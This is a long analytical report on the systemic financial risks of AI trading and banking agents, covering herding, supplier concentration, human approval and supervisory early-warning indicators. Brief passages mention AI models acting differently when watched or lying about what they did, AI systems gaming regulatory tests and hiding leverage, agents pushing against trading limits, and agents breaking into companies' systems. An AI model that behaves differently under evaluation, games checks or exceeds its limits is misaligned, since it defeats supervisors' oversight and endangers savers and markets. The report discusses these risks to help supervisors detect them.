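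AI openly controlled very little money. Exchange-traded funds that used it to choose their holdings had less than $1 billion in assets. Job advertisements also suggested slow change. The share of US advertisements for traders, portfolio managers and similar staff that mentioned AI skills rose from 4.5% in 2019 to a peak of 6.6% in 2022, then fell to 4.9% in 2023.

AI-driven exchange-traded funds traded much more often than other funds, and the three that the IMF examined traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. This fits the idea that AI adds to trading when markets are under stress, but the sample is very small. The IMF chapter also cites research on AI-powered mutual funds, which replaced their holdings less often than funds run by people. The higher turnover may therefore be due more to how those exchange-traded funds worked than to AI itself.

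IMF staff also tested whether market prices had begun to reflect written information faster. They measured how US share prices reacted to the published minutes of Federal Reserve meetings, which are long and complicated. They compared 15 releases before 2017 with 15 afterwards, choosing only those that had moved the S&P 500 by more than 0.2% after fifteen minutes. In the later group, price movements in the first 45 seconds were a better guide to the price at fifteen minutes.

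The IMF chose 2017 because researchers published the design behind today's LLMs that year. But models that could read such a document well came several years later, and trading firms improved their other software in the meantime. The comparison therefore shows that reactions became more accurate, but not that LLMs were the reason.

The best data are on older trading algorithms, which had come to account for about 70% of US share trading. The IMF found that sudden jumps affecting only a single share became rarer in five-minute prices for 235 US shares from 2007 to 2024. It also found signs that the algorithms pull back under stress. When investors expected large price swings, traders hid more of the orders they placed and cancelled fewer, and the fall in cancellations suggests that high-frequency firms were less active. These findings match Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction of calmer ordinary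 days and worse extreme ones, but they are weak evidence about LLM agents.

The IMF's tone has since changed. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Tobias Adrian, July 2026) describes AI as increasingly embedded in trading and investment across the major capital markets. Adrian says future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information in parallel. He names reliance on a few cloud, data and model providers as the main systemic risk in the infrastructure behind markets. He also warns authorities against favouring a short list of approved AI providers, because a rule meant to keep out unsafe products could leave every bank using the same ones.

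### Shared suppliers and cyberattacks

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, set eleven existing features of AI against five familiar sources of systemic risk: funding long-term assets with short-term money, holding the same assets as others, links between institutions, reliance on services that nobody else can provide, and leverage. In a later policy note, Cecchetti and colleagues single out five of the features.

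| Feature of AI | How it could add to a crisis |
|---|---|
| Few providers | A failure at one provider affects many institutions, and switching is expensive |
| Similar models | Institutions build up the same positions and react alike to bad news |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Hidden links between firms become visible only once a crisis has begun |
| Excessive trust | Users follow the model without checking, then abandon it together when they discover an error |
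| Speed | Losses and sales spread before anyone can stop them |

Loss of trust in AI is a possible trigger that Danielsson and Uthemann's model lacks. Research finds that people lose faith in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after a mistake. If a widely used model turned out to have underestimated the risk of certain bonds, its users might all sell those bonds on the same day. This could happen even if the AI only gave advice, because the danger would come from people's reaction to it.

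The comparison is careful but not based on measurements. Each cell shows whether a link exists but not how strong it is, and Cecchetti and colleagues call their list speculative and incomplete. They also stress that the dangers come from how firms and individuals choose to use AI, which is similar to Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that the underlying causes are old.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, has focused on different concerns at different times. It reported to the G20 on AI in November 2024, consulted on guidance for firms in June 2026, and wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026.

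| FSB document | Main concern | Does it deal with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Report, November 2024 | Reliance on outside suppliers, similar behaviour in markets, cyber risk, and weak models, data or governance | Mostly AI in general |
| Consultation, June 2026 | Weak controls inside firms that adopt AI | Yes, including agents that plan and act with little supervision |
| Letter, August 2026 | Cyberattacks that use advanced AI | Only in passing, as it notes the models' growing autonomy |

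The FSB's June consultation comes closest to the subject of AI agents. It warned that more autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system and strongly encouraged company boards to consider safeguards, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Its twelve proposed practices cover governance, the management of AI systems from design to retirement, cyber risk and outside suppliers (TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026)). These are mostly measures that one firm can take alone, and many firms could follow all twelve and still have agents that sell the same shares at the same time.

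By August, cyber risk had become the priority. Seers reported for Reuters that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England governor and FSB chair, called it AI's most immediate threat to the global financial system and said that many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models. In his letter, Bailey treated agents and share prices as separate problems. The FSB (2026) warned that borrowing in bond and share markets, combined with high valuations and optimism about AI, could amplify a fall in prices.

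Officials may rank cyber risk first because the evidence for it is stronger. By August, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, but nobody had documented a market crash or bank run caused by agents. The officials' ranking therefore reflects which risk is most immediate, and trading agents could still do more damage in the long run.

The Bank of England has said more about agents than most authorities. In her June speech, Breeden reported that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but said this could change quickly. She pointed to the length of software task that the best AI models can complete, which doubled about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. That means yearly growth rose from about threefold to eightfold. Better software skills don't automatically lead firms to let AI trade, but they make doing so more tempting.

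In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, but it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". According to the record of its November meeting, it still considered the use of AI in systemically important functions to be limited. It also called for an assessment of safeguards across the whole system, beyond individual firms' controls, as agents become more autonomous.

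### The case that agents will do little harm

People caused every past financial crisis without AI agents, so sceptics can reasonably ask whether the agents would behave worse than the people they replace. An agent has no job to lose and doesn't get tired, and the LLMs in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment copied other traders less than finance professionals had. During the sell-off of autumn 2026, the models Zhang followed mostly kept recommending shares. In the IMF's optimistic scenario, AI keeps trading in conditions where older algorithms switch themselves off, so fewer buyers disappear in a crash.

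AI could also prevent some bad surprises. If prices reflect news sooner and more accurately, fewer shares become so overvalued that their prices later collapse. Cheaper analysis could bring more buyers and sellers into markets that now have few, such as those for some corporate bonds. A bank could use AI to detect that a borrower is in trouble months before its staff would.

Similarity between traders isn't new either. Cecchetti and colleagues note that finance professionals learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that the four largest suppliers of risk management systems already hold more than half of the market. Agents would add to the danger from similarity only if they were more alike than today's traders and programs.

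Firms may also never give agents enough authority to cause a crisis. Most people the IMF interviewed in 2024 were uncomfortable with AI that traded without human oversight, and they ruled out strategies that nobody at the firm understood. A bank that can't explain a loss to its regulator has good reason to keep a person in charge. High-frequency trading is an encouraging precedent because supervisors never matched the trading firms' technology, and Cecchetti and colleagues see no sign that this harmed the financial system.

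The argument about panic is the most vulnerable of these, because Hansen and Lee's agents copied the crowd when told to maximise profit. Zhang's models gave advice and had no loss limits that could force them to sell. High-frequency trading is also a less reassuring precedent than it looks. High-frequency firms hold few assets for long and seldom owe money to depositors who might rush to withdraw it, so their mistakes rarely reach institutions that others depend on. Mistakes by agents that manage savings or move deposits could reach those institutions more easily.

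The argument about authority is convincing for large institutions, which have compliance departments and a lot to lose, but it is weaker for households. Robinhood offered trading agents to ordinary customers less than two years after the IMF published its interviews, and those customers don't have to justify a bad trade to anyone.

### How similar agents will be

Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms to adopt similar AI because successful designs spread and only the largest banks can afford to build their own. Smaller banks would buy ready-made products from a few suppliers. IMF staff also considered a more favourable possibility, in which AI discovers new trading opportunities and makes strategies more diverse in normal times, but they thought the models might still all adjust their portfolios at once after a shock.

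Experiments support parts of both views, since LLMs largely agreed when they judged prices but could split over whether to run. The Bank of England is working on simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. These should help explain the cause, but they can't show how similar the agents in real use are.

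To settle the question, researchers would need order data from agents at many firms and from accounts that people manage with similar holdings and goals. They could then compare how alike the orders are within each group, on ordinary days and on the worst days. If the agents' orders were no more alike than the people's on the worst days, the case against similar models would be much weaker. A few weeks of data from calm markets would reveal very little, since both sides accept that agents may trade differently from one another then.

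### How quickly firms will delegate authority

Everyone the IMF interviewed in 2024 expected people to stay involved in decisions, especially those about large sums, for another three to five years, which means until sometime between late 2027 and late 2029. The Bank of England's committee is less sure that people will stay involved that long. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt any such assurance, because they argue that firms which remove people from decisions will react faster than their competitors and win business from them, so the others will have to follow.

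The UK survey of October 2026 supports the slower view, since few firms planned to let agents execute trades. But competition could change those plans if a rival let agents trade and had one good year.

This disagreement is easier to resolve than the others, because some of the evidence will come with time. Researchers could check sooner whether firms that remove human approval earn more than similar firms that keep it, after adjusting for risk, as the competition argument implies they should. If they do, promises to keep people involved will become expensive to honor, and supervisors would be unwise to rely on them. Otherwise, other firms will face little pressure to remove human approval.

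### Whether a person can approve each action

Firms mention human approval more than any other safeguard. A person "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the agent and can step in. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that neither arrangement lets experts effectively oversee AI that operates at machine speed. Breeden told central bankers that relying on a person in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". In November, the Bank's committee called for arrangements that keep human involvement effective as agents become faster and more autonomous.

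The difficulty is mostly the volume of trades. Suppose a firm has 20 people who each need three minutes to check a proposed trade, so together they can check 400 an hour. On an ordinary day, the firm's agents propose 100 trades an hour, and staff check each one properly. On a bad day, the agents propose 4,000 an hour, so staff can either spend 18 seconds on each or check a tenth of them properly and leave the rest waiting. Human review therefore fails when it matters most, unless the firm has decided beforehand what happens to proposals nobody has read.

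That decision could determine whether approval steadies the market. If unread proposals expire, the queue slows selling even when staff misjudge individual trades. If unread proposals go through automatically after a few minutes, approval offers almost no protection in a crisis. Expiry can also do harm, because some of the delayed orders would be purchases that might have supported prices, or sales that a fund needed to make to repay a loan.

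Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed advice they knew came from AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. This suggests that human approval could fail even if people had enough time.

The objection to human approval is strongest for small, frequent actions, such as placing the pieces of a large order, and much weaker for big decisions. A fund that wants to sell a tenth of its bonds can usually wait for a manager to read a one-page summary. A firm could let agents act alone below a certain sum and require approval above it, but the limit would have to apply to its agents' combined trades, because otherwise a hundred agents could each sell slightly less than the limit.

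Firms could test whether human approval would work in a crisis. They could take the trade proposals from a real day of heavy trading, insert some that are clearly wrong, and ask the usual staff to approve or reject them at the speed of a crisis. Measuring the share of bad trades that staff caught at several speeds would show when approval stops working. Such a test is inexpensive and would be more informative than a written policy that promises human oversight.

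### Whether existing rules are enough

Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools are "likely sufficient" if regulators adjust them. They suggest reviewing how much capital and cash banks must hold, widening the use of trading halts, and checking whether central banks can lend quickly enough and to enough kinds of institution. IMF staff likewise thought in 2024 that existing rules already covered many of the risks. Danielsson and Uthemann disagree, arguing that current rules can't effectively prevent or resolve a crisis driven by AI. Breeden takes a middle position, noting that today's rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and suggesting that more sophisticated governance may be needed.

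The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Cecchetti and colleagues concede that a few dominant providers, similar models and more cyberattacks may require fundamental changes to banking rules. They also base their view on developments up to autumn 2025, before the largest US banks began blocking customers' agents and agents broke into real companies.

Adjusting a rule can also be a major change. The bank in the earlier example, which lost 10% of its deposits every hour, would need to raise cash worth 80% of its deposits to survive eight hours. If it had to hold all of that in liquid assets, it could use only about a fifth of its deposits for ordinary lending. Pledging loans to the central bank in advance would limit its lending much less, but the bank would then depend on the central bank lending at once.

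Danielsson and Uthemann propose emergency lending that starts automatically when markets reach a set level of stress. They expect this to discourage panic as well as relieve it. If AI systems take into account that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, a strategy that makes money only after a larger fall is no longer attractive.

A known limit on losses can also encourage people to borrow more. Cecchetti and colleagues list public safety nets among the reasons banks already take more risk than is good for society. An automatic facility would also lend before officials knew whether a bank was insolvent or only short of cash. Lending only against good collateral, and for less than its value, would reduce the possible loss to the public but exclude the institutions with the weakest assets.

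A realistic exercise could show whether current rules would cope. The Bank of England has run one in which financial firms described how they would react to a market shock, then responded again after learning how others had reacted. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI could make such exercises faster and allow more rounds. A version for agents would have to include the firms' actual software, since managers may not know what their agents would do. It would also have to use banks' actual pledged collateral and central banks' actual lending hours. If banks in the exercise ran out of cash before help arrived, adjusting the existing rules would not be enough.

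## Early-warning indicators that supervisors could monitor

Much of the disagreement over AI agents in finance persists because few authorities collect the data that could settle it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes an early 2025 survey of how its members monitor AI, which received 28 replies. Fewer than half of the authorities that replied collected data every year, none did so more often, and few gathered anything on whether AI makes firms' trades more alike. Supervisors could still build a workable set of indicators, largely from records that banks, brokers and exchanges already keep.

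### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator is one that supervisors can measure, moves before the damage occurs, and points to an action somebody has the power to take. Market volatility, the most familiar warning sign, is easy to measure but may move too late. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a share market in which AI agents manage clients' savings. Annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents held 15% of all shares. Yet in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trades pushed the market down by at least 2.2%. A supervisor who watched only volatility would have had no warning of those periods.

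Someone also has to act on the indicators. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank would usually raise a concern with the firms involved first and then speak to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). That procedure suits a problem that builds over months but would be too slow for a bank losing deposits by the hour.

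It helps to separate slow indicators from fast ones. Slow indicators show how much harm a shock could do, and they give supervisors time to require lower limits on agents or more collateral at the central bank. Fast indicators appear when selling or withdrawals are already under way. They leave only minutes or hours to respond, so they help only if officials have agreed beforehand what they will do.

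| Indicator | Condition for a crisis | Warning time | Data today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that agents can move without approval | Agents control enough money | Months | None, since surveys count firms |
| Agreement between agents in the same stress scenario | They respond alike | Months, until the next model update | Research experiments only |
| Concentration of suppliers and base models | They respond alike | Months | Partial, with new UK reports from March 2027 |
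| Leverage in the markets where agents act | Leveraged or run-prone institutions take the losses | Weeks to months | Regular reports, with delays and gaps |
| One-sided orders and few standing offers to trade | They outrun the brakes | Minutes to hours | Good on exchanges, but nothing marks agents' orders |
| Deposit outflows by the hour | They outrun the brakes; official support comes too late | Hours | Payment records exist, but regular hourly reports do not |
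| Near-misses and incidents | Mainly that they outrun the brakes | Varies | Partial, mostly on cyber incidents |

### Slow indicators of vulnerability

#### Money that agents can move without approval

Supervisors could track how much money AI agents can move in a day without a person's approval. For each account, this is the smaller of the balance and the agent's daily limit on unapproved transactions. Suppose a broker has 150,000 customers whose agents control $4,000 each with no daily limit. Forty funds have agents that manage $500 million each but can trade only $20 million a day unapproved, and 200 wealth managers have agents that advise on $1 billion each but need approval for every trade. Together these agents manage or advise on about $220 billion, but they can move only $1.4 billion a day without approval. The broker's customers account for $600 million of that and the wealth managers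 for none.

Banks, brokers and fund managers know both numbers for each agent they run or host, so supervisors could collect them in a short quarterly return and check the answers against actual trades. European Union rules already require investment firms' transaction reports to identify the person or algorithm behind each investment decision, and an extra code could mark AI agents. Deposits are harder to monitor because banks can't always tell whether an agent or its owner is acting.

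The total amount that agents may move without approval would usually rise over months as customers and firms grew used to delegating. It could also jump overnight if a large platform raised its default limit, so platforms would need to report such changes in advance. If the total became large compared with what a market can absorb, supervisors could cap the amount for each platform.

#### Agreement between agents in the same stress scenario

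A supervisor could measure how similarly firms' AI agents would react to market stress by sending many firms the same hypothetical bad day in the markets. Each firm would run the agents it actually uses on this scenario in a test environment, with their usual instructions, holdings and loss limits, and report the orders they would have placed. The supervisor would then add up the orders and compare the total with normal trading.

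For example, suppose 30 firms' agents can each trade £200 million, and 24 sell while six buy. Net sales are £3.6 billion. If the agents had chosen independently, with buying and selling equally likely, the typical gap between sales and purchases would have been about £1.1 billion. In a market that trades £12 billion a day, the extra sales would matter. The firms' human managers should also take the test, for comparison.

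No authority has such a measure yet. The Financial Stability Board says that direct indicators of AI-driven correlation, including stress-test results, are "not currently available". The closest official work is a herding simulation that the Bank of England is building with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). In the simulated market, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents will manage portfolios alongside programs that follow fixed rules. The project will produce a proof of concept and a report with measures of AI behaviour, according to a project poster. The project's entry, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no results. The results will concern simulated managers, so they will provide a method for testing real firms' agents more than a measure of current risk.

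In April 2026 the Bank of England also told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI, with a focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs (Bruce, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It was responding to the committee's complaint that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach. By October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

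A test may not show how an agent behaves on a turbulent day. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and act differently when watched, according to 信報's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). Supervisors could reduce this problem by disguising the test scenario as an ordinary stream of prices and news, and by comparing the agent's responses with its real orders on the next turbulent day.

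In Kohli's simulation, the correlation between agents' opinions was a poor guide to how far their selling would later push down the whole market. Agents that shared an opinion mostly sold one stock to buy another, so their total holdings of shares stayed about the same. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut risk when volatility rose or losses reached a limit. Spreading the agents evenly over ten AI providers had no measurable effect on these sell-offs. Varying the settings of the risk rules, spreading sales over five days and capping the agents' share of trading in a panic together reduced them by 63%.

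Kohli's agents followed fixed equations, however, and an LLM that reads frightening news may decide to leave the market. Models in Wang and Saxena's hoax tests often did this with a single share. Supervisors can start testing before this question is settled, but they need to test the whole agent, including its loss limits, and record whether it leaves the market or only changes what it holds. If the loss limits caused most of the selling, firms could vary them at little cost. If the models' judgement caused it, supervisors would have more reason to worry about how few models there are.

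#### Concentration of suppliers and base models

A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share, which is 0.25 for four equal suppliers and 1 for a monopoly. Kohli calculates 0.66 for AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of worldwide use. Consumer chatbots are only a rough stand-in for the models inside trading agents. The Bank of England's surveys cover finance more directly. The Financial Stability Board notes that in 2024 the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that UK firms named in these surveys, up from 18% in 2022.

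In Kohli's simulation, this concentration score did not help predict ordinary sell-offs, but prices fell much further under high concentration when a false pessimistic signal reached only one provider's agents. They fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the market and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Concentration is therefore best read as an estimate of how much harm one faulty update or poisoned data source could do. A high score would be a reason to stagger updates and rehearse switching to another supplier. The time a switch takes is also worth recording, since a second supplier is little use if moving to it takes a month.

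From 18 March 2027, the Bank of England and the other UK regulators will require firms to report on their suppliers, which should help to measure concentration. These reports will be most useful for AI if they name the underlying model as well as the company that sells the product, because ten suppliers may all resell the same model. Firms also classify models differently. Some treat an outside model as their own once they have adapted it, while others still list it as a third party's.

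Even a complete register would not capture every shared weakness. Members of an expert group run jointly by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority noted that failures can coincide even when the models differ, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

#### Leverage in the markets where agents act

Leverage is the best-established of these indicators. The Bank of England tracks hedge funds' borrowing against gilts, and US regulators receive regular reports from large hedge fund managers, who must also report extreme losses and sharp increases in margin demands within 72 hours. Supervisors can use these data in the earlier formula for forced sales, *r* = *n* × (*L* − 1) × *A* × *k*, to estimate how close a market is to the point where each round of selling is larger than the last.

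AI agents change two of the terms. Agents that respond alike raise *n*, the number of funds that sell together. Agents that used to buy when prices fell and now sell raise *k*, the effect of each sale on the price. A supervisor could therefore calculate *r* twice, once from past behaviour and once with the results of the agreement test. If *r* is 0.6 in the first calculation and 1.2 in the second, the agents have moved the market past the threshold even though nobody has borrowed more. Lenders could then ask for larger safety margins on new loans. Imposing these on existing loans while prices are falling would force the sales that supervisors want to prevent.

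This indicator misses borrowing that nobody adds up across lenders. Archegos, a US family investment firm, built huge share positions through contracts with several banks, and each bank saw mainly its own part. When the firm collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion. Estimates of *k* are also least reliable in a panic, when they matter most, because buyers disappear.

### Fast signs of stress

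Fast warnings matter most in sudden crashes. When Kohli replayed past market falls with AI agents holding 10% of the market, the agents deepened the Covid crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the longer declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

#### One-sided orders and market depth

Supervisors can compare sell orders with buy orders and track market depth, the value of standing orders near the current price. Depth gave some warning of the 2010 flash crash. By the time the mutual fund company began its sale, standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half since that morning. In markets without a central exchange, the spread between buying and selling prices is a simpler check. The Bank of England found that gilt spreads remained within historical norms in November 2026.

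The 2010 crash also shows how hard it is to establish that a fast warning signal works. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011) that their measure of one-sided trading, VPIN, had given warning before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), found that VPIN peaked only afterwards and that its apparent power to predict volatility came mostly from its mechanical link to the amount of trading. Anyone who proposes an order-flow alarm for AI agents should have to show that it gives better warning than a simple count of trades.

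Kohli used order flow over a longer period, to rank how fragile a market is. Leaving out a scaling factor, the index is

*Y* × *σ* × √*s* ÷ (1 − *κ*),

where *Y* is the strength with which orders move prices, *σ* is the market's daily volatility, *s* is the typical daily swing in the agents' combined net orders as a share of all trading, and *κ* measures how much they sell in response to falls that their own sales cause. With *Y* at 1, *σ* at 1% and *κ* at zero, the index is 0.1% if the agents' net orders swing by 1% of trading, and 0.2% if they swing by 4%.

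Kohli calculated the index over the first half of each of 240 simulated economies and used it to forecast the worst agent-driven falls in the second half. In 80 economies not used to fit the forecast, it explained 56% of the variation in those falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, the correlation of their opinions 12%, and the concentration of providers none. The result favours measures of what agents do over measures of how they are built. However, the test probably overstates the index's accuracy, because the index and the simulated markets share the same assumption about how orders move prices. The forecasts were also off by 0.39 percentage points on average when a typical fall was 0.87, so the index is better at ranking markets than at predicting the size of losses.

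To use this indicator, supervisors would need the agents' combined net orders across many platforms. Kohli proposes that each platform add up its own clients' trades and use encryption that reveals only the total for all platforms, with a little random noise to protect individuals. With 100,000 clients, the noise changed a related measure of correlation by only about 0.2%. Platforms would first have to mark which orders come from agents, an administrative step that is harder.

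#### Deposit outflows by the hour

Outflows are informative only when compared with what is normal for that bank at that hour, because wages and tax payments cause large movements on predictable days. After subtracting the normal amount, a supervisor can estimate how long the bank could keep meeting withdrawals, and so how much time officials have to act. The earlier example bank with pledged loans would last seven hours if it lost 10% of deposits an hour, but 35 hours at 2%.

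Central banks already hold much of the raw data because large payments pass through their settlement systems. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used such records to identify 22 US banks that suffered runs in March 2023, far more than the number that failed. Regular reports from banks are slower. The largest US banks report their liquidity to the Federal Reserve every business day, but Silicon Valley Bank, which was smaller, reported monthly.

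A run by agents might leave traces before the money moves, because agents would first check balances, compare the bank's news with that of its competitors and set up new payees. Banks that block outside agents already count the blocked attempts, and a sudden rise at several banks at once would be reason for supervisors to call them. If customers' agents carried the verifiable identities that the Mills Review proposes, banks could count their requests directly.

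Early warnings help only if the central bank can lend in time. Supervisors should therefore use regular drills to measure how long an emergency loan takes to reach a bank after it asks for one, and compare that time with the rate of deposit outflows. If a loan takes six hours to arrive and a bank losing 10% of its deposits an hour can last seven, officials have one hour to decide whether the bank is solvent. Shortening the process or having more collateral in place would give them more time, but both require preparation before a crisis.

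#### Near-misses and incidents

A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent's order that a limit blocked, a purchase that staff reversed because it was based on a false headline, or the use of an emergency stop. Near-misses are valuable because they are much more common than crises and because they test the safeguards. If blocked orders are becoming more common, the limits are working but agents are trying to exceed them more often.

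Supervisors have to adjust the count of near-misses for growth in agents' orders. If near-misses rise from 20 to 40 a month while orders rise from one million to four million, the rate halves from 20 to 10 per million orders. Firms also have to be willing to report. US aviation has encouraged reporting since 1976 by letting pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot fine them. Finance already has a standard template for reporting cyber and operational incidents, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, which the Financial Stability Board suggests using for incidents that involve AI.

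Counts of incidents in news reports are a poor early-warning indicator, because speeches about a danger would raise them even if the agents had done nothing. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards records Breeden's warning about trading agents as an event in its own right, in an entry labelled as AI-generated (*Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, 2026).

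### How often an alarm would be wrong

Crises are rare, so even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, and an indicator catches 80% of crises but also gives a false alarm in 10% of calm years. Over 1,000 years, it would catch about 16 of 20 crises and give about 98 false alarms, so only about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
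|---|---|---|---|
| Years with a crisis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Calm years | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, come before a crisis. The indicator is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of a crisis from 2% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.5%. But officials who treated each alarm as a forecast would be wrong six times out of seven, and people would stop listening to them after a few such years.

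Monitoring more indicators leads to more false alarms if supervisors react to any single one. If each of seven independent indicators gives a false alarm in 10% of calm years, at least one will do so in 52% of them. Waiting until two indicators agree works better. If their errors are unrelated, the probability of a crisis when both give an alarm is 57%, although the pair would catch only 64% of crises. In practice their errors would be related, because a bad week in the markets affects order flow, leverage and deposits together. If the second indicator gave a false alarm in half of the years in which the first did, the probability would be only 21%.

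Supervisors should therefore weigh the cost of a measure against the damage it would prevent. If the probability of a crisis is 14%, a measure that would halve the damage is worth taking if it costs less than 7% of the full damage. Calling banks to check that their collateral is in place easily meets this test, as does asking brokers to lower agents' limits for a week. Ordering hedge funds to cut their debts doesn't, because it could start a fire sale. Shutting down agents is also risky. Members of the Bank of England's expert group worried that a kill switch could stop payments as well as the faulty system.

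An alarm can also bring on the event it warns of. Danielsson points out that lower thresholds for action can make institutions exit at the same moment. If a regulator published an alarm about deposits at a named bank, customers' agents would read it within seconds. Attackers could use public measures of stress to time their attacks. Slow indicators are safer to publish than fast ones, and publishing them gives firms a reason to correct their own positions.

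The 80% and 10% in this example are invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real values for AI agents. Supervisors can estimate an indicator's false-alarm rate by running it for a few years. But because agents have not caused a crisis, estimates of the indicator's ability to catch one will rely on simulations and older episodes such as those of 2010 and 2022.

### Firms that adapt to the measure

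Firms change their behaviour once they know what supervisors measure. If firms must report only the money that agents trade without human approval, a firm can have an employee click "approve" on every proposal and report zero. Danielsson expects AI to make this problem worse, because the rules for individual firms are public and change slowly, which makes them easy for a program to optimise against. An AI system told to raise profit within the rules could find forms of borrowing that do not count as leverage, or arrange a portfolio to pass a known stress test while its real risk stays the same. If many firms use similar models, they may also find the same loopholes, and their hidden risks would appear in the same crisis.

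Supervisors can make indicators harder to game by changing the test scenarios each time and asking for raw records alongside summaries. For example, the time an employee spends on each approval is harder to fake than a statement that a person approves every trade. Measures of results, such as orders and outflows, are harder to game than firms' descriptions of their systems.

### Models that change within months

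The UK survey of AI in finance ran in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. If a supplier updates its model every three months, it releases eight versions in the two years between recent surveys. Members of the Bank of England's expert group reported that suppliers often give firms little notice of changes or information about them. A test of agreement between agents therefore applies only to the versions tested, and may be out of date before the supervisor publishes the results.

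Supervisors could rerun the test after each major update, which is feasible because software can complete it overnight. Suppliers could give them early access for this purpose. Supervisors would need to keep some scenarios unchanged to compare versions, and keep those scenarios secret so that nobody could train a model on them. They would also have to run each one several times, since an LLM may give different answers to the same question and a change in one firm's result could otherwise be due to chance.

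### Supervisors who use the same AI

Supervisors need AI themselves. Danielsson describes supervision that still depends on PDF reports, database extracts, inspections and conversations, while firms use AI to write the reports. An LLM could search thousands of supplier contracts for firms that use the same base model, or compare incident reports in many languages. Central banks have started to use AI agents. The Bank of England had 2,000 of them across its 5,800 staff and expected to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. These totals don't show how many of the agents help with supervision.

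*MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) describes a tool for central bank economists that runs on an ordinary commercial coding agent. The agent works from written procedures, a checked dictionary of standard economic models and a tested library of reference code, which leave it less room to make things up. The same approach would suit supervisors who need to defend a calculation to a bank that disputes it.

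But if supervisors and firms rely on the same few models, they may overlook the same dangers. If the firms' model and the supervisor's model each miss 10% of hidden weaknesses and their errors are unrelated, only 1% escape both. If the two models are the same, almost the full 10% escape. Agreement between them would then look like confirmation, as Danielsson warns. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as an exception among the authorities. A different model helps less than the arithmetic suggests, because developers train most models on much the same text.

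Before supervisors rely on their own AI, they could test whether it misses the same weaknesses as the models that firms commonly use. They could hide invented weaknesses in old records, such as a loan disguised as a trade or a supplier listed under two names, and give the records to their AI, the firms' models, a simple program with fixed rules, and experienced examiners. If only the examiners or the fixed-rule program found a weakness, the check for it should stay outside the AI.
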